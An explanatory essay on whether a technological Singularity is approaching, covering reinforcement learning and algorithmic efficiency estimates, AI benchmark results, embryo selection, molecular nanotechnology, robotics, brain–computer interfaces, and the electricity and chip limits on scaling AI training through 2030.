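Training a model only to predict text does not directly reward it for solving problems correctly. Since 2024, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times and writes out its reasoning. A program checks the final answer, or runs the code the model wrote, and training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method alone had raised one model's score in an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

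Developers train models to use tools in a similar way. The model issues a command, receives the result and selects its next action, and the reward depends on whether it completes the task. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

The method works best when a program can easily check the result. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research question or running a business, where it may take years to see whether a decision was good. Models that reason at length also cost more to run.

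### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves as the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls. If training a model to that level takes 3 × 10²³ operations one year and 10²³ the next, efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers calculate "effective compute" by multiplying this gain by the computing actually used. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

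Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with their scores at predicting standard collections of text. They then took Hoffmann's scaling law and let the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year, Y₀:

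effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

The rates a and b are the ones that best fit the models' scores. Computing is proportional to N × D, so the computing needed for a given score halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years. The fitted rates give a halving time of about eight months, or nearly a threefold gain in efficiency per year. In the same analysis, more computing still contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

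Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates gains of about 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
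|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, before any later training, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | About 6 times | Wide |
| MIRI | Matching the benchmark scores of earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 times (median) or 60 times (weighted average) | 2 to 200 times, around an overall forecast of 20 |
| Epoch AI's informal guess | All training, including reinforcement learning | About 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

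MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures how fast developers catch up with existing models. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller ones on its output, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to distil. MIRI's figure also includes gains from reinforcement learning, which Ho's team left out. Some recent models may also do well on benchmarks because their developers trained them for those tests.

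MIRI's data are also noisy. The author drew a separate trend line for each level of performance, and the gains ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training explained the result. Excluding them lowered the weighted average from about 60 to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure. But the median is still a poor guide to how fast the most advanced systems improve.

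### How much of the gain depends on scale

Some better methods help large models far more than small ones, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut the computing required by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern transformer was 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but a direct comparison found it only 7.9 times as efficient.

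The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. This happens when loss falls at different rates. Suppose that, after subtracting the unavoidable part, the LSTM's loss falls as C^(−x) and the transformer's as C^(−y), where C is training compute and y is larger than x. The transformer's advantage then grows as:

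advantage ∝ C^(y/x − 1)

If y is 1.3 times x, for example, every tenfold increase in computing doubles the advantage.

Gundlach's team extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 value from the trend in notable models, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann's team had found. At small scales, all the improvements they could account for together gave a gain of less than 100 times.

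The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. One recent improvement, which activates only part of a network for each token, makes transformers roughly twice as efficient at any scale, so they show no yearly progress when compared with ordinary transformers. Measured against an LSTM, they seem to become 63 per cent more efficient each year, but only because developers keep training larger ones.

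The result is plausible but needs testing at a larger scale. The biggest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM results to about 100,000 times as much computing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the general point, estimating that the transformer has a 10- to 50-fold advantage at large scale.

Better data may explain much of the remaining gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the changes in network design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with the changes in public training data between 2019 and 2025. The older data was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer data came from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. They found that better data made more difference than better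 design, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on design hardly mattered. Design and data also interact, since a network that wastes less computing can learn from more text.

If most efficiency gains appear only at large scale, a chip shortage would slow progress in software as well. Researchers would also find good ideas more slowly, because a method that works well in a huge model may look useless in a small one.

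### What current systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

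ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the ordinary code around it.

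The hardest tier of FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected 43-problem version.

These results rule out the strongest form of Lanier's claim, since people have now written software that learns to do difficult intellectual work. They also fit Vinge's expectation that capable software would arrive after the hardware. But all three tests use tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, and most jobs also include tasks that have neither.

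### What may still be missing

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, still thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling them "not a viable path". He wants systems that learn how the physical world works by predicting what will happen in it. He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability:

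(1 − e)ⁿ

Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it, and they now complete tasks that take many thousands of tokens. If they couldn't reverse their errors, an error rate of one in a thousand tokens would make a 1,000-token answer right only 37 per cent of the time.

Reliability is still a serious problem. METR's headline figure is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, and few employers would accept such a high failure rate. If a model with a 16-hour horizon were equally likely to fail at any moment, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about five hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures don't follow this pattern exactly, but the calculation shows how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Automatic checking helps where a test or a proof can reveal a mistake.

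The psychologist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. He recommends combining them with programs that follow explicit rules. Developers have partly done so by letting models use calculators, code and proof checkers. This supports his proposal but weakens his prediction that progress would stall, because the combination grew out of the language models he criticised. In September 2026 he still denied that GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence.

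Learning from few examples and learning continually on the job may be the largest gaps. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data, and suspects that developers have mainly given them more and better data. In his 2025 essay, he argued that developers would have little reason to train models in one office skill after another if they were close to a system that learns as people do. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a company might sell models with trained-in skills now while it looks for a better learner.

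Defenders of the current approach reply that models can keep notes and read long documents, so they can use new information without changing their parameters. This works for facts and instructions, but it is a poor substitute for the skill a person builds over months of practice. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

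Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers and a co-founder of OpenAI, expects new ideas to matter more. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. The large gains of 2026 don't settle whether he is right, because outsiders can't tell how much came from new methods and how much from more computing and data.

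## Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics and brain–computer interfaces

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. People would first reprogram their biology, then rebuild their bodies and brains with molecular machines, and finally create intelligence greater than their own. By robotics he mainly means human-level AI, with or without a body. Lists of the fields the Singularity depends on include brain–computer interfaces largely because of Vinge, who thought improving people might be easier than building AI.

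These fields could help cause the Singularity, or superhuman machines could improve them afterwards. Kurzweil expects both. But a field can help cause the Singularity only if it increases intelligence before AI does, and AI has advanced so fast that slower routes have little time left.

### Genetics

DNA sequencing is the best evidence that exponential growth extends beyond computers. Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, reported that the cost of reading one letter of DNA had fallen from over $10 to under a cent in ten years, halving every year. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost halved every 14 months on average, but most of the drop came in a few years after 2007, when machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once replaced older ones. From late 2015, the cost took more than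 six years to fall by a little over half. In 2025, the company Ultima Genomics advertised an $80 genome, but that price excludes some costs that the institute counts.

Researchers can sequence DNA cheaply without knowing what the sequences do. Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) makes a similar point about blood tests. A chip that takes many more measurements from one drop of blood helps doctors little until they know what the measurements mean.

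Embryo selection is the most direct way to use sequencing to raise intelligence. A fertility clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A program then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a score, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest. The expected gain in IQ points, compared with choosing at random, is roughly:

gain = i × 15 × √(r²/2)

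Here i is how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos is likely to be (1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten). One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. r² is the share of people's differences in IQ that the score explains, and the formula halves it because embryos with the same parents differ less than strangers do.

| Share of differences explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
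|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 16 per cent | 4.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 50 per cent | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used the equivalent of the bottom row to estimate what much better genetic data might allow. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from choosing among ten embryos with the scores then available. In 2025 the American company Herasight claimed a score that explains about 16 per cent of the differences.

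Real gains would probably be smaller. Many couples get fewer than five usable embryos, and the best-scoring one may not lead to a birth. Part of a score's apparent accuracy comes from differences between families' homes, which don't help to choose between siblings. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because researchers built them mostly on Europeans' DNA.

Even the full 11.5 points would make a person brighter but not superhuman. Shulman and Bostrom therefore considered repeated selection, in which scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm and breed several generations in the laboratory. They thought ten generations might add as many as 130 points, far beyond the range in which anyone has tested such scores. The method depends on making human eggs and sperm from other cells. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made egg-like cells from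 human skin, but the few resulting embryos that survived for six days had abnormal chromosomes.

Time is the greater obstacle, because a child selected as an embryo in 2026 would start a research career around 2050, two decades after Vinge's latest date for the Singularity. Genetic enhancement is therefore very unlikely to cause it, though advanced AI could speed up the research.

The most striking forecast for biotechnology has also proved wrong. In his 2001 paper, Kurzweil expected that within a decade medical advances would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about five weeks a year.

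### Nanotechnology

Kurzweil's second revolution depends on Eric Drexler's idea of an assembler, a machine that builds objects by guiding individual molecules into place. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) describes a tabletop unit containing trillions of molecular robots. A central computer sends them all the same instructions, and each robot uses a small memory to block those that don't apply to the part it is making. The robot has one arm, with a chemically reactive tip that picks up a fragment of a molecule and bonds it to the growing part. The assembler's walls keep out stray molecules.

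There have to be this many robots because atoms are so small. Twelve grams of carbon contain 6 × 10²³ atoms, so an arm that placed a million a second would need 19 billion years to place them all, while a trillion arms would need a week. Drexler's original solution was for assemblers to copy themselves, since one machine becomes a trillion after 40 doublings.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers could not work. He and Drexler debated the question in 2003 in C&EN, a chemistry magazine. Smalley said an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of their atoms. Kurzweil replied that Drexler's design has only one probe and relies on chemical reactions to release its load.

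The physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem in a 2008 article, which the Foresight Institute's *which ways to advanced nanotechnology* quotes at length. Inside a living cell, water molecules constantly bombard everything, parts bend at random, and nearby surfaces stick together. Proteins would coat a nanobot and might clog its gears. Cells work because evolution has exploited these conditions, so Jones expected advanced nanotechnology to use soft, biological designs. He thought rigid machines would have almost no economic importance if they worked only in a cold vacuum.

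Drexler's supporters answer that stiff materials limit the shaking. Heat moves a tip by a typical distance of:

distance = √(k_B × T ÷ s)

T is the absolute temperature, s is the stiffness of the arm and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the distance is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The forum discussion *the hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature, and that a machine could keep a vacuum inside it and make products that work outside.

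These are good answers for a factory, but not for the nanobots that Kurzweil wants to send through the bloodstream, which would face exactly the conditions Jones describes. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones argues that Drexler's designs leave many vital parts unexplained and that nobody has a clear path to them from present technology, though he doesn't claim that they break physical laws. In the comments, the physicist Philip Moriarty noted that nobody had yet carried out even one of the basic chemical steps Drexler proposed.

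The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has now carried out several steps of this kind. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon chip. On a second silicon surface, they mounted molecules that each held a carbon pair under a protective iodine atom. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site, then removed the iodine, lined the molecule up with the site and switched off the voltage. They brought the surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonded to the chip. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the molecule released its carbon.

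The first step worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team's largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms, and its longest chain has four. Building two four-atom chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, which multiply to about a 70 per cent chance of completing the structure without an error. At 97 per cent per step, a 1,000-step structure would come out right about once in 17 trillion attempts.

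Longer structures will therefore need better tools and a way to repair mistakes. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) made progress on both in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper from the same company. They changed a single germanium atom in the tool to carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon atoms in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees above it. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, another could remove it. But 163 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 2 per cent, and their largest structures involved only about ten removed atoms.

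Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that these results support Drexler's view, against Smalley's, that tools can control chemical bonds by position, but don't amount to an assembler. That is a fair assessment, although Biostasis promotes cryonics and has an interest in molecular repair. All the results come from one company, and its tools work in a vacuum, at very low temperatures and one at a time.

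Kurzweil expected full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s. Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* gives his reasoning about when self-replicating machines would arrive. A Nobel laureate had told him they were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a century at the current rate of progress, but he believed the rate doubled every decade, so he expected them in 25 years. (At a smoothly doubling rate, they would take 30.) He had made the same argument in a talk in November 2000. The 25 years have since passed, and nobody has built such a machine.

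His forecast looks better if nanotechnology means anything with parts smaller than 100 nanometres. That definition includes every modern processor and the fatty particles that carry the active ingredient of mRNA vaccines. The vaccines fit Jones's expectation of soft nanotechnology. Neither processors nor vaccines are a step towards an assembler. An assembler now looks more like something superhuman AI might design than something people will need before they can build such AI.

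### Robotics

Some sceptics doubt that intelligence is enough without a body. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, said that human evolution had produced much more than intellect, including hands, and that he couldn't see how machines would close the gap. In the same report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that a true general intelligence would need a two-year-old's recognition of objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought it might take ten years or a hundred to build a machine with all four.

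AI systems now do very well at language and recognising objects in pictures, but robots still lack the dexterity of a six-year-old. In a 2025 essay, Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous by watching videos of people, because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. The company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025, and planned to have human operators control the robot remotely during chores it hadn't learned.

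Robots do better in factories, where the surroundings are predictable. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, most of them arms that repeat a fixed set of movements. In 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during an 11-month trial at a BMW plant, which was useful work but limited to one task. Moravec had forecast general-purpose robots with the mental power of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. The first two dates passed without a mass market for robots that could do many different jobs.

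Whether this delay matters depends on where the runaway happens. AI systems that improve themselves by writing better software can use existing data centres, where people can replace broken parts. Experiments in chemistry or biology also require physical work, but for a while people can do it by following a machine's instructions. Robots become necessary when the runaway extends to the physical economy, because a world that doubled its output of factories and power stations every year would soon run out of people to build them. An intelligence explosion could therefore start without robotics, but the transformation of human life that Kurzweil describes probably requires it.

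### Brain–computer interfaces

Brain–computer interfaces could cause the Singularity directly if they made their users superhuman. In 1993, Vinge described what this might require. A link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. He thought adding a fast new path to the brain's existing ones would be far harder.

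Brain–computer interfaces have helped patients at well below 100 bits per second. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported that its first user, a man paralysed below the shoulders, controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second. Decoding speech is faster. The paralysed man whose words neural networks decoded in 2024 has 256 electrodes in his brain and communicates at about 56 words a minute, according to a 2025 preprint. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary speech carries about 39 bits per second in many languages. If ordinary speech runs at 150 words a minute, his rate is about 15 bits per second.

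Animal tests have exceeded Vinge's first figure. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from implants in sheep. However, the company measured how accurately a computer could use the sheep's brain activity to identify sounds played to them, not how fast the sheep could send messages.

Engineers are much further from Vinge's figure for the optic nerve. PRIMA, a chip placed under the retina, has 378 electrodes and has restored some central vision to people with a common form of age-related blindness. In results published in 2025, 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. If each electrode were simply on or off in 30 images a second, the chip would deliver about 11,000 bits per second, about a hundredth of Vinge's figure. PRIMA also avoids the problem that worried him, because it stimulates surviving cells in the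 retina, which pass the signal on through the eye's own wiring.

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on thin, flexible threads, and by January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials. Most of the threads in its first user pulled out of position within weeks, although new software recovered much of the lost performance. In 2024 another company, Precision Neuroscience, laid 4,096 electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain, but only briefly during surgery.

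Vinge's boldest suggestion was to install the electrodes while an animal's brain was still forming, so that the two would grow together. In 2025 a team at Harvard did this with tadpoles. They placed a soft mesh of electrodes on the embryo, and it spread through the brain as the brain folded into shape. The mesh only recorded brain activity, so the tadpoles gained no new senses or abilities.

None of this amplifies a healthy person's intelligence. Someone who can speak already sends information to a computer more than twice as fast as the man in the 2024 study, and a screen sends information through the whole optic nerve without surgery. To amplify intelligence, an implant would have to do something different from speech or sight, such as add to memory or reasoning, and no human trial has come close.

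### Whether every information technology grows exponentially

Kurzweil calls exponential growth "an inherent property of technology", not just of chips. Nordmann thought this was Kurzweil's central mistake. Moore's law held for so long partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to meet it. Advocates then applied the same curve to biology, nanotechnology and the cognitive sciences, where nobody had a comparable plan.

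His example was the brain–computer interface. He wrote that people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. He argued that if that rate of progress continued, interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. The table compares his trend with the best-known later results, converted at his eight bits per letter and six characters per word, including the space.

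| Year of report | What the user did | Speed | Bits per minute | Nordmann's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Not stated | 5 letters a minute | 40 | 40 |
| 2017 | Moved a cursor over a keyboard | 39 characters a minute | 310 | 150,000 |
| 2021 | Imagined writing by hand | 90 characters a minute | 720 | 3 million |
| 2023 | Tried to speak, with about a quarter of the words wrong | 78 words a minute | 3,700 | 14 million |
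| 2025 | Tried to speak, with up to 99 per cent of the words right | 56 words a minute | 2,700 | 60 million |

Ordinary speech comes to about 7,200 bits a minute on this scale. A twentyfold gain every four years would have passed that rate in about 2013, so the date of 2020 doesn't follow from Nordmann's numbers. His starting point was also too low. A 2002 review by Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues put the best interfaces at 10 to 25 bits a minute, so part of the growth he described never happened.

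Nordmann was right that the curve was worthless as a forecast, but the prediction he ridiculed was fairly accurate. By 2023, only three years after the predicted date, an interface had reached half the speed of speech. Nordmann had also argued that using an interface would always be more tedious than talking, because users must concentrate so hard on each bit. Researchers avoided much of this effort by decoding movements that people already know how to make, such as those of the hand or mouth.

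Most of the gain came from better decoding rather than from more electrodes. Neural networks and language models improved decoding by recognising patterns in the recordings and guessing the most likely words. The first person in the BrainGate trials, in 2004, had an implant with 96 working electrodes. Neuralink's has 1,024, so the number in a typical long-term implant doubled about every six years. At that pace, implants would not have one electrode for each of the optic nerve's million or so fibres until the 2080s. Interfaces therefore benefited from exponential growth in computing, although their electrode counts grew more slowly.

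Kurzweil doesn't seem to have answered Nordmann's example, but he generally answers such objections as he does for computers, by saying that a new method takes over when an old one levels off. Vinge was more cautious, agreeing with Nordmann in the 2008 report that anyone who forecasts directly from trends risks embarrassment. He relied mainly on the trend in computer hardware.

Brain–computer interfaces are harder to improve than chips or sequencing machines, although the move from cursors to handwriting to speech looks like one method taking over from another. Chipmakers and sequencing companies can shrink the working part and run millions of copies side by side outside the body. Every electrode in a brain displaces living tissue, and each new design needs surgery and years of trials with a few volunteers.

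The present method also can't produce words faster than the user tries to say them. To get past this limit, researchers would have to read thoughts before they become movements, which Nordmann said would require far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain activity. In 2025 a team at Stanford decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy, but this inner speech still comes one word at a time.

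## Electricity, chip factories and training data

A common objection to extending exponential trends is that growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run short. Kurzweil replied that technological growth draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the tools that each stage of technology provides for the next, and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but he didn't expect computing to approach that limit this century. He may be right about physics, but there are much closer practical limits, such as connections to the electricity grid, which a data centre can wait years to get.

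In 1998, Bostrom identified funding as one of these closer limits. He wrote that a new chip took about 400 engineers to produce, a chip factory could cost over $2 billion, and the industry spent $20–30 billion a year on research and development. These sums had been growing, and he warned that progress could slow when funding levelled off, "as it sooner or later will".

Physical inputs matter more now because training compute has grown about fourfold a year, much faster than chips have improved. Each generation of models therefore needs more power, chips, data and money than the last.

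### How large a training run could be by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether fourfold growth could last until the end of the decade. The researchers estimated how large a training run each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Supply assumed by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
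| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Present methods of connecting chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a 2024 report by Epoch AI, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be possible by the end of the decade. It predicted that power would be the first limit and chips the second. Growth has stayed close to that path. The largest run recorded by September 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and fourfold growth a year from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ around the start of 2030.

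Latency is the least familiar of the four. Developers divide training data into batches, and the chips have to finish one batch before they start the next. Each layer of the network adds a short delay to every batch, however many chips share the work. Epoch AI's example is a model with 700 trillion parameters, batches of 60 million tokens and a delay of 120 millionths of a second per layer. Its figures imply about 850 layers and 230 million batches:

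850 layers × 0.00012 seconds × 230 million batches ≈ 2.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or nine months

That run would take about 6 × 10³¹ operations. Even the lowest estimate of the latency limit is 15 times the size of the run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, so the limit is unlikely to matter this decade.

### Electricity

An H100 chip needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the power for networking, cooling and other equipment. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of these chips, which needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would involve 5,000 times as much computing. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

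Other estimates for 2030 are similar. Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* reports that Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute project one training run will need more than 4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* projects that the largest AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts if past growth continues.

The largest site today has reached the bottom of the range that Epoch AI gave for 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computers at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, could draw 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Cooling adds roughly another fifth. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was second with 946 megawatts.

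The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI found in June 2026. The difference implies that computing per watt at these sites has risen by about 40 per cent a year.

If the power record kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 3.9 gigawatts by June 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have only 2.3 gigawatts by then. A company could still build a larger site by that date, since the fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years.

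Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in computing power will slow because larger data centres generally take longer to build. One of its examples, Meta's Hyperion site, was due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have 1.6 gigawatts in 2028. Builders have therefore shortened at least one of the longest waits, though the site has yet to open.

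The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects slower growth worldwide. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres of all kinds will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The 2030 figure is an average of 108 gigawatts, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Data centres' electricity use rose by 17 per cent in 2025, and use by AI-focused centres rose faster, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

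The highest projections are much larger. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites research by the RAND Corporation that AI data centres alone might need up to 327 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Data centres use only about half of their capacity on average, so they would draw about 160 gigawatts, 50% more than the IEA expects for all data centres. RAND assumes that chip supply keeps growing exponentially, while the IEA expects bottlenecks in the next few years. The IEA's projection is the better guide to how much electricity power systems will deliver, though AI companies might want an amount closer to RAND's.

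### Waiting for the grid

Expanding the grid takes longer than building power stations, so a data centre can be ready long before the grid can supply it. Companies can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new US power plants recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transformers can take two years to arrive, and a new transmission line usually takes about ten.

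Many AI companies avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) notes that Musk's company opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days by installing gas turbines. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis.

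Gas turbines are now scarce too. By late 2025 GE Vernova, one of the few companies that make the largest turbines, had orders stretching into 2029. Data-centre owners have turned to smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells, whose electricity usually costs more.

Governments and grid operators have also begun to set limits. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to be able to disconnect in an emergency. Rising bills could lead to stricter rules. In early 2026, wholesale electricity prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres.

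### Whether AI companies can buy their way out

The argument that enough power stations can be built is that they cost much less than the chips they would supply. An H100 and its supporting equipment cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they use. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 if it captures its carbon dioxide. Epoch AI calculated that building and running all the necessary power stations would add only about 20 per cent to the cost of the hardware. This figure would rise to 40 per cent by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient.

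Waiting for electricity can cost a company more than the electricity itself. If a $30,000 chip is useful for four years, leaving it idle for one year wastes $7,500, while the electricity to run it for that year costs about $1,300 at ordinary US rates. A company would gain by paying several times the normal price for power if that let it start a year earlier.

Data centres could also reduce the shortage by using less electricity at peak times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent in this way, equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, could free 76 gigawatts of capacity on the US grid. He adds that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

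Developers can also divide one training run among several sites, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model. The run could then use several local power supplies. The sites need to exchange results only after each batch, and a signal takes just 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre.

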